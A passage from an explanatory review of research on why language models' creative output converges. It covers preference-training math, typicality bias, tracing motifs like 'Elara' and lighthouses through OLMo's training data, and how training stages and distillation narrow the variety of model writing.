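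Each model answered up to eight times and each person once, but this doesn't inflate the 69%. If every model contributes equally, the top answer's expected share would be the same with one randomly chosen response per model. Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This comparison is slightly biased toward making the models look more uniform, because it uses each model's most frequent answer but only one response from each person, which may not be that person's usual answer.

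### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model came up with uses for ten objects and answered, once each, the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared each model only with other providers' models from the same period.

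The average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last on the object task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat prompts. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time.

The consistent direction makes it unlikely that a few unusual models caused the trend, but the decline could still come entirely from newer models writing longer lists. Patel and colleagues embedded each full list of uses as a single text. In the brick example, going from five uses to ten lowers the distance from 0.38 to 0.23, a larger drop than the one they observed. They include limits on response length among the checks still to do.

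They didn't test people, but Wenger and Kenett's participants had an average distance of 0.738 on a similar object task, measured with the same embedding model. Even the earliest models were therefore probably much more alike than people are.

One-word answers show a less consistent trend. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

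### Free choice of subject

There is good evidence that different models' writing is more alike than different people's when the task is to write a story from a set prompt or give a short answer. But all of these tasks supplied a starting point, such as a plot idea, three words or an object.

No study has yet compared models with people given the same free choice of subject. Wang and colleagues collected 400 essays, all from models. Hamilton and Mimno compared generated stories with novels and forum posts, and Matthews and Hamilton compared generated poems with published ones, but the human writers were not responding to the models' prompts. It is therefore unknown whether people given the prompt "Write about anything you want" would write contemplative essays as often as the models did (84%).

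A study of 100 people could measure how often people write contemplative essays, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each person would write one essay in a supervised room, from the same prompt as the models and at a similar length. The same labeler would have to read both sets of essays without knowing which were written by people. The study could compare the result with the models' existing 84%, without collecting new essays from them. Each model wrote the same number of essays, so picking one at random from each would give the same share on average.

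## How training on human preferences narrows what a model writes

Preference training adjusts a model until its answers score highly with people, or with a reward model that predicts people's scores. The standard explanation of mode collapse starts from the quantity this training maximizes. A little algebra gives the probabilities a perfectly trained model would have, which can then be compared with those it started from.

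### A reward minus a penalty

If developers maximized the reward alone, the best model would give only its highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The endless wedding parties at OpenAI came from something close to this, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats such a collapse as a flaw in the objective itself. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it was before preference training. For a given prompt, they maximize

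Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Here y is a possible answer, R(y) is its reward, p(y) is its probability under the model in training, and q(y) is its probability under the reference model. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

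In the example with five story settings, a model that always answered "lighthouse" (probability 0.60 in the reference) would have a divergence of ln(1/0.60), or 0.51. A model that always answered "desert" (probability 0.04) would have a divergence of 3.22. The divergence is much smaller when a model concentrates on an answer that was already common.

The best possible probabilities are

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

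where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β ln p\*(y) − β ln q(y) + β ln Z. After substitution, the terms with q cancel and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*.

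Training therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results. If every answer has the same reward, the probabilities stay the same. If the reward for "village" is 0.1 higher than for the other four settings and β is 0.1, its probability increases by a factor of e, or about 2.72, relative to theirs. After rescaling, "lighthouse" has a probability of 0.45 and "village" 0.40, and the chance that two answers agree falls from 42% to 37%. Training can therefore narrow or widen the output, depending on which answers have higher rewards and how large the differences are compared with β.

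### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically give higher scores to familiar-sounding text. (This is a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench.) They base the idea on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. They call the tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

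R(y) = u(y) + α ln q(y),

where u(y) is the true quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the last term is a deduction, and it is larger for less probable answers. Since exp((α/β) ln q) is the same as q to the power α/β, the best probabilities are now proportional to

q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities of the five story settings and rescaling them has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. "Lighthouse" rises from 60% to about 87%, and the chance that two answers agree rises from 42% to 76%. "Desert" falls from 1 answer in 25 to 1 in 260. With an exponent of 3, it would fall to about 1 in 3,500.

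Sampling from the trained model at a temperature of 2 would restore the original proportions among equally good answers. But it would also halve the effect of quality, turning exp(u/β) into exp(u/2β), so weaker answers would become more common.

The bias matters most when many answers are about equally good, because it then acts as a tiebreaker. For example, in a sample that Zhang and colleagues print, five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, about a car that "ran over a fork in the road". As a remedy, they propose asking for several answers in one prompt, with a probability for each.

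### Estimating the bias

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They then computed how probable each answer was, averaged over its tokens, under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

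They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which is usually used in RLHF to relate rewards to choices. Under this model, the odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B are exp(R(A) − R(B)). They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

This bias is mild in a single comparison, but training can greatly amplify it. With the Llama estimate, an answer one standard deviation more typical than another equally correct answer wins about 59% of the time, or at odds of 1.42 to 1. The reward difference is ln 1.42, or 0.35. With β at 0.05, this difference multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by exp(0.35/0.05), or about 1,100.

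Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clumsy or confusing answer may be less probable and less helpful, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for clear writing. In the team's check on four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This doesn't settle whether it is, because most of those datasets had no separate correctness ratings to adjust for. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of them, so not all of this is evidence about people.

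The estimates can't go directly into the exponent 1 + α/β either, because the formula uses the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, while the estimates use the average log probability per token. For answers of n tokens, the exponent is 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.05, that is 12.4 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for one of 200 tokens. The factor of 1,100 applies at either length, because long texts differ so much in total probability that even an exponent of 1.06 has a large effect.

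Favoring more probable texts also doesn't necessarily make a motif more common. Suppose half of all stories contain a lighthouse and every story has the same probability. Raising these probabilities to any power leaves them equal, so the share of lighthouse stories stays at half. It grows only if individual lighthouse stories tend to be more probable than other stories. That is plausible for stock plots, but the HelpSteer estimates don't test it.

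### Narrowing without biased raters

Collapse can happen without typicality bias. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that the optimum under common training settings often has a single peak. At the optimum, the ratio between two answers' probabilities is their ratio in the reference model times exp((difference in reward)/β). With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and a reward difference of 0.1, that exponential factor is about 10⁴³.

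Training with a KL penalty can still narrow what a model writes, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The paper correctly proves that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model did. But that probability can be so small, such as 10⁻⁴³, that a reader will never see the answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues also considered answers with exactly equal rewards, as in mathematics training that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Lowering β makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one only if the rare answer has a higher reward. If "desert" had a reward 0.27 higher than "lighthouse", it would become more likely than "lighthouse"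 once β fell below about 0.1.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model was rewarded for writing either 1 or 2. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model writing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model was more likely to write at the start.

The optimum would keep the original ratio, so it doesn't fully explain a run that ends with only 2s. The path of training probably contributes. In the simplest version, a model has one adjustable score per answer, and each step changes that score by the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 and earn a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.40, so the scores rise by 0.18 and 0.06, and the more common answer's lead grows even though the two rewards are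 equal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward fewer answers to reward maximization itself, with the KL penalty only opposing it.

Real chat training can narrow a model's answers much less. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small Qwen model on user requests with a reward model, two standard methods lowered the average embedding distance between its answers from 0.220 to about 0.193. The number of distinct answers hardly changed.

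### When people disagree about the best answer

Disagreement among raters can lead to the same concentration. Suppose 60% of people prefer a story set in a village and 40% prefer one set in a harbor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of 60/40. If the reference model gives both settings equal probability, the optimal model's odds of choosing the village are 1.5 to the power 1/β. Those odds are 60:40 when β is 1, but about 3,300 to 1 when β is 0.05.

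Such disagreement is common in the human ratings in Infinity-Chat. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings on 50 open-ended prompts, with 25 people judging each item. For 18,750 of the ratings, people scored single answers from 1 to 5, with 15 answers per prompt. For the other 12,500, they chose between two answers, with ten pairs per prompt. On many pairs, people were widely split over which answer was better.

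The team compared the ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose probability for an answer served as its score. All three kinds of score tracked people's average ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, so training favors one of them.

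Some of the drop would occur even if the scoring errors were no larger. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Its scores would correlate with true quality at 0.71 among answers whose quality also has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but at 0.37 among more similar answers, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The errors still matter, because when β is small the formula magnifies score differences between equally good answers.

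The correlations also don't show which answers the errors favor. Parikh cites the study as showing that judges and reward models "prefer the modal outputs", which goes further than these results. A researcher could use the ratings to help test that claim by checking whether reward models favor the more probable of two answers that people rated equally.

### What experiments have found

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, setting β to 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version at temperature 1. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and in embeddings, although a test for logical contradictions found no clear difference.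 GPT-4, standing in for human judges, rated the RLHF model's summaries higher.

They also compared summaries of different posts and found that RLHF reduced variety, but by much less. Picking the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 16 SFT summaries for each post left variety across posts about the same or higher, so the reward model alone did not explain this drop. In a second task, where the models followed general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, but they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

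When Kirk and colleagues increased β, the summaries became less varied. This contradicts the simple theory, in which a larger β should keep the model closer to its more varied reference. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and a real run may stop somewhere else.

Later work found that the effect of preference training depends on the training that came before it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of OLMo 3 through the same kinds of training on different data. Averaged over 15 tasks, DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in meaning from one version and 4% from the other, which had already lost 62% during SFT. By contrast, a study by Liu, as reported by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, found that variety fell during DPO but not during SFT.

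The loss of variety can come with a large gain in quality. The effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 at the end of assistant training, but a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

More data would not necessarily remove the narrowing that preference training causes. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used supervised fine-tuning to train four models on people's answers to social surveys. Beforehand, three of the four repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of answers in its data, so its errors shrink as the data grows. Preference training has a narrow optimum,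 and more comparisons only bring the model closer to it.

### Why separate models might agree

Sharpening explains why one model repeats itself, but it makes different models agree more often only if they already favor the same answers. Suppose a second model has the probabilities from the example in reverse order, with "desert" at 0.60 and "lighthouse" at 0.04. The two models give the same answer 8.2% of the time before sharpening and only 0.9% of the time after sharpening with an exponent of 2. If the two reference models had been identical, the rate would have risen from 42% to 76%.

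Similar raters could also make models agree. Both models give "library" a probability of 0.10. If a shared reward makes it 100 times as likely relative to the other options, its probability rises to about 92% in each model, and the match rate rises from 8% to 84%. With β at 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.23 is enough to produce this change.

There is some evidence that reference models are alike. Parikh took the roughly six most common answers in each of 96 one-word categories and compared their probabilities in four base models. Each base model ranked the panel's favorite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Typicality estimates based on Llama and GLM, which come from different companies, were also close. Much less is known about how similar the raters are, because companies seldom publish their preference data. At least some of the judgments come from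 shared sources, since OLMo's DPO data includes pairs judged by a GPT model. Jiang and colleagues do not settle why models are alike.

Typicality bias also does not easily explain why models favor these particular answers. Raising the reference model's probabilities to a power never changes the order of equally good answers, so it should favor common names over "Elias", which is rare in published fiction. In Parikh's census, the panel's favorite was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency among the 122 answers to "pick a word". A word's general frequency is only a rough guide to its probability as an answer to a particular prompt. Still, if raters did not specifically reward "Elias" or "serendipity", the reference model must already have favored them. The reference model is usually the model after SFT, not the base model.

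## Tracing recurring motifs to training data and training stages

To trace a motif to its source, researchers need the training data and the checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save after each training stage. Most companies publish neither, but the Allen Institute publishes both for OLMo. It also publishes the later-stage data and checkpoints for Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The later stages, together called post-training, are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

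Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's data for the words that fill its stories. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared checkpoints and also trained their own models. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Hamilton and Mimno point to the outsized influence of a small part of the post-training data, while Fortier and colleagues argue that models probably learn the answers they give most often in pretraining, and that post-training only reveals and amplifies them.

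### Searching OLMo's data for a lighthouse

OLMo 3 trained on about 3.89 billion documents, including 33 million labeled as literature. To separate stories from other text, Hamilton and Mimno had GPT-OSS 20B sort 200,000 passages into fiction and nonfiction, then trained a small classifier on those labels. On 400 test passages, the classifier identified 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it labeled as fiction were nonfiction.

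The table shows how often some of the core words occur, per million words, in the web fiction in OLMo's pretraining data, the stories in its post-training data, and the stories OLMo wrote for the study.

| Word | Web fiction | Post-training stories | OLMo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
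| keeper | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| mayor | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |

Elara is the most common of the three names in the post-training data, followed by Elias and then Mara. OLMo's own stories have the same order, while web fiction has the reverse. Three names would be in the same order by chance one time in six, but the pattern suggests that OLMo learned its favorite names after pretraining.

The lighthouse doesn't fit this pattern. The word "lighthouse" appears only about twice as often in the post-training stories as in web fiction, and far less often in those stories than "mayor", yet OLMo writes "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor". "Keeper" is rarer in the post-training stories than in web fiction. Word frequency in the training data therefore can't explain why OLMo favors this setting.

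Only about 3.9% of the 78,958 post-training stories (3,053) contain any of the 11 core words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. These figures describe the three datasets, not a model changing over time, and the stories come from different sources. Three-quarters of the stories derive from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, and 2.6% of those contain a core word. The share is 20.4% among 1,650 stories from a set of prompts with several constraints each.

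For the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. But DPO favors whatever is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained a core word, the pairs would do little to promote those words, but the effect could be strong if only 1% did. Counting the rejected stories would help show how strong the effect was.

A motif can also be rare across all the stories but common among those that matter most, the ones that answer a bare request such as "Write a story". Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, which people presumably requested by name. Suppose only 200 of the stories answer a bare request, and 100 of those contain a lighthouse. Those 100 would be 0.13% of all the stories, but a model that faithfully copied the pattern would put a lighthouse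 in half of its answers to bare requests. Hamilton and Mimno give no separate count for bare requests.

They offer a different conjecture, which they do not test, that training may steer models toward the "safest" stories in the data, leaving lighthouse keepers and clockmakers. On close reading, they found crude humor and adult content in several of the topics they identified, although OLMo rarely writes such material.

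Core words appear in 88.3% of the four models' stories. For safety training alone to produce that share, it would have to rule out 99.5% of the 75,905 stories without a core word, including many harmless ones, and leave only about 400. The conjecture is more plausible combined with the previous point, since few stories about cartoon characters would be natural answers to a bare request anyway.

Finding the words in the data also doesn't show that those stories caused the pattern. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Hamilton and Mimno's search as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents, but showing the cause would require retraining the model without the 3,053 stories and checking whether the lighthouses disappear. Hamilton and Mimno did not do this.

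### Similarity after each stage

Fortier and colleagues gave OLMo and Tülu checkpoints the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used. As in the original study, they collected 50 answers per prompt from each checkpoint and averaged the cosine similarities between them.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
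| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that strong convergence is already present after SFT. The OLMo figures support this better than the Tülu figures do. In the reexamination by Schaeffer and colleagues, answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and the smaller Tülu model's score after SFT, 0.706, is within that range. DPO then removes about a third of the remaining distance in both Tülu models. The test also has no baseline from before SFT, because the researchers left out base models, which don't reliably answer requests.

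The prompts with the most similar answers after one training stage were largely the same ones after the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. Fortier and colleagues take this to mean that later stages raise the general level of similarity without changing which prompts produce the most similar answers. But some prompts leave less room for variety, and those would rank high at every stage regardless of the training.

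### Planting metaphors

Their training experiments are more informative because they changed the data and measured the effect. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and 950 examples from LIMA, a small fine-tuning set that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y" to these examples. None of the 30 used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles (the Y terms) they expected for those topics.

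After this training, the model's favorite vehicle was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. On average, the favorite appeared in 39% of 100 answers. Training had taught the model the form without supplying the vehicles, so Fortier and colleagues infer that the preferences were already in the base model. One weakness is that Claude wrote the 30 examples, so they could have taught the model to write like an existing assistant as well as to use the form.

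Next, in separate training runs, they planted one metaphor for each topic, using the same request that later served as the test prompt. Planting the most common vehicle raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The sixth most common vehicle, which for time was a thief, reached only 1% to 12%. Planting food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", had little or no effect on any topic, although each appeared 14 times in training, once in every pass through the data.

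Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a metaphor but not introduce one. In their follow-up, however, the model adopted the sandwich metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies of it, which limits that claim.

Amplifying a motif and introducing one may be the same process with different starting frequencies. In a repeat of the experiment that adjusted all of the model's weights, planting a river metaphor raised its share from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about 6.8. If one planted metaphor always had that effect, a vehicle that started at 1% would rise to about 6%, within the range for the sixth most common vehicles. One that started at 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 7 in 10,000, and a sample of 100 answers would still have a more than 90% chance of not including it. If each extra copy multiplied the odds again, five copies would raise this rarer vehicle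 to 59%.

The real effect is less regular. The photograph already had a 79% share for nostalgia, and planting it lowered that share slightly. Still, the sandwich result shows only that fine-tuning needs more examples to teach a rare motif. OLMo's post-training data contain thousands of stories with core words.

### What base models already favor

Fortier and colleagues also prompted three base models directly: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the completions were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help.", each model mostly used one image, a river for Llama (87% of completions) and a thief for OLMo (85%) and Qwen (76%). All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Qwen most often compared hope to a lighthouse (34%).

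These favorites sometimes change during post-training. The OLMo base model's favorite metaphor for time was a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print for OLMo after SFT, DPO and RL all compare time to a river. Llama's favorite metaphor for language changed from a bridge to a map after the training on form alone.

The favorites also depend on the rest of the prompt. After three well-known metaphors, a base model completed "time is" with a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. After three less conventional ones, it did so in 29%, and the other answers compared time to 26 different things.

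A list that includes "Love is a battlefield" is probably a list of clichés, so an accurate predictor of text should continue it with another cliché. Similarly, "Sure! Happy to help." looks like the start of a chatbot's reply, and recent web text includes many such replies. A base model that follows this opening with a metaphor chatbots often use could be imitating the chatbots in its pretraining data. The preference for that metaphor would then be latent in the base model but would not have come from human writing.

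### How a rare motif can be latent

A motif can be rare in pretraining text and still be highly probable in the right context. Its overall frequency is an average over every context in which it might appear:

P(motif) = Σ P(context) × P(motif | context).

Suppose one document in a million is a chatbot's reply to "Write a story", and half of those replies contain a lighthouse. OLMo's pretraining data would then include about 3,900 such replies. They would put a lighthouse in only one document in two million, which would hardly change a count of lighthouses across the whole collection. But the base model could learn that half of these replies contain a lighthouse, and SFT would then make such replies the model's normal output.

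The two studies are therefore compatible, although neither tested this account. It could be tested directly by giving OLMo's base model a bare story request, with and without a chatbot's opening line, and counting how often lighthouses and the name Elara appear.

The word "serendipity" is a similar case. Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the SFT version chose it 14% of the time, although only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. The model could have learned the habit from those few examples. The base model could also have already had a weak preference for the word, since an answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 199 attempts about one time in seven.

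Researchers can study random number choices more closely because they can list every possible answer. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave 15 tasks, such as rolling a die, to successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They started the model's answer with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

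The base models' favorite numbers depended heavily on the opening. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and the answers closely followed one of the distributions the base model already produced. Samanta and colleagues call this distribution the seed, by analogy with a seed crystal. DPO and RL then moved more probability onto the seed's most common numbers in nearly every task.

However, they found each seed by searching the base model's 100 distributions for the one closest to the SFT results, so the seeds describe where SFT ended up but don't predict it. The search also failed on tasks closer to free writing. None of the openings revealed a seed for color names or one-word metaphors about time.

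*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculates the probability of every number, without sampling, for 15 pairs of base and assistant models. When the models chose between 1 and 30, assistant training made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs, but the favorite number stayed the same in only three. Before assistant training, Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share of the probability, and afterward it chose 17 almost every time. Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B favored 17 before assistant training and chose 15 more than 99% of the time afterward.

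Both results can hold if a base model has many distributions and each prompt reveals only one. But this weakens latency as an explanation, because if some prompt matches almost any outcome, calling an outcome latent doesn't explain why training selected it.

### Why studies point to different stages

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to DPO, not SFT. Liu asked models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped each model's ten answers to a question by similar wording. For Zephyr, an assistant based on Mistral 7B, all ten answers fell into a single group on 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

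Those percentages correspond to 0, 3 and 8 of the 200 questions. Liu's other measure, the average number of groups, fell by about the same amount at each stage. The single-group measure changes only when all ten answers to a question become alike, so a gradual loss of variety during SFT may not show up until DPO makes the answers to a few questions alike. Liu's tests found a statistically significant drop at both stages, although Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite the study as showing that SFT preserves variety.

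| Study and model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zephyr | Questions with one group of answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Liu, Zephyr | Groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Liu, Tülu 3 8B | Groups among ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 (after DPO and RL) |
| Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3 Think | Variety in meaning, relative to base | 100% | 38% | 34% |
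| Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3 Instruct | Variety in meaning, relative to base | 100% | 62% | 39% |

Tülu 3 8B appears in two of the studies, with opposite results. Liu found that SFT removed a small amount of variety and that later stages restored most of it. Fortier and colleagues found that DPO made the answers much more alike. The two studies used different kinds of prompts. Liu asked factual questions, such as what happens to swallowed watermelon seeds, where ten matching answers may all be correct. Fortier and colleagues used open-ended requests.

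The measures also differed. Liu's groups depend on wording, while embeddings mostly reflect meaning, and variety in one can rise while variety in the other falls. When Karouzos and colleagues had OLMo write stories, the score for variety in wording rose over post-training, from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think version, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

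Answer length also affects sameness. In Liu's tests on a Qwen model, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% to 8% when the limit on answers rose from 40 tokens to 200.

SFT can also have very different effects depending on the examples. OLMo's Think version went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the narrowed model that this stage produced and went through SFT again on examples from more sources, including several GPT models. Variety then rose from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the makeup of the data determines where variety disappears, though they compared only two versions, which also had different starting points.

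Their third version applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. It kept 93% of the variety, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Whether preference training reduces variety can also depend on how variety is defined. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts two answers as different only if they differ in a way that matters for the task. By that measure, further preference training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct didn't reduce variety and sometimes increased it. But the model had already gone through assistant training, and much of the narrowing could have happened by then.

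For open-ended prompts, the evidence suggests that much of the narrowing begins during SFT. Parikh also found that SFT was the largest step toward the answers other models give. But DPO clearly adds to the narrowing in Tülu and in OLMo's Instruct version, so neither stage alone is responsible in every model.

### Why models from different companies agree

The main explanations for agreement between companies' models are shared web text, shared preference data and training on other models' output.

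Companies collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web, and base models share some preferences. All three base models in the metaphor tests chose a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. Samanta and colleagues also found that distributions from one family's base model could match the other family's answers after SFT, though they again selected the best match from 100.

Shared web text doesn't fully explain why models make the same choices. In Ansari's tests, base models choosing a number between 1 and 30 gave 10 and 20 about as much probability as a uniform choice would. The assistant models, which came from several companies, gave them 6% of that, so they had all acquired a habit that their base models didn't show under a comparable prompt. Fortier and colleagues also report a preliminary analysis in which frequency in pretraining text alone did not predict which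 answers models converge on.

The evidence that models share preference data is weaker. Hamilton and Mimno write that all current models have likely trained on the preference data that contain the core words. Zephyr's preference training did use UltraFeedback, a public dataset that is also in OLMo's data. But only 341 of the stories they found come from UltraFeedback, and about 47 of those (13.8%) contain a core word. The study does not show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used UltraFeedback.

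OLMo's shared preference data also consists largely of other models' output. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains that many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 such pairs. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from the output of 23 open models. A company that builds its data this way can give its model the habits of another company's models without copying that company's preference data.

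Experiments show that such habits pass from one model to another. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), researchers trained models on the output of known "teacher" models. Each trained model reproduced its own teacher's characteristic phrasing more than that of other teachers, even after the researchers removed formatting markers.

A model can also pick up a teacher model's preferences from text that never mentions them, which is known as subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this as happening when both models share the same base parameters, so it can't easily explain shared motifs in models from companies that train their own base models. For a motif to pass between those models, it would probably have to appear in the text itself.

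Elara is the best example of a motif that may have spread this way. The name is almost absent from the novels and Reddit stories that Hamilton and Mimno checked, but it occurs 108 times per million words in OLMo's post-training stories, many of which came from ChatGPT and other models. Copying doesn't explain why the first model used the name so often. It also doesn't explain why current models overuse different names, such as Elias in Gemini and Mara in GPT, unless they were trained on output from different models or their preferred names changed later.

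How much the leading companies train on each other's output is unknown. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says that most of the strongest models may already have learned from one another's output, but that legal constraints limit the practice between American companies. Models can also learn from each other's text indirectly, through web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

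Outsiders can't inspect the closed models' training data, but they could test whether these motifs appear without model-written text. They could train a base model only on text from before chatbots became common, then use examples written by people to teach it to answer requests. If it still wrote about lighthouses, other models' output could not be the cause. If the lighthouses disappeared, the older web text would be a much less likely source.

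## Getting more varied writing from the same models

A different setting or prompt should bring back some other answers if training has only made them less probable, but if training has removed them, only further training will help. Each remedy therefore also tests what a model can still write, provided that the ideas change along with the wording and the text is still worth reading.

### Changing the odds of each token

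Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more variety, but it often adds little. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 990 ideas from a model fell into 89 combinations of categories at a temperature of 1.0 and 97 at 1.5, while 990 ideas from people fell into 209. At 2.0, the model's output was often too garbled to categorize. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) also found that AI stories were still less varied than people's at a higher temperature, and suggests that the extra variety may reduce coherence.

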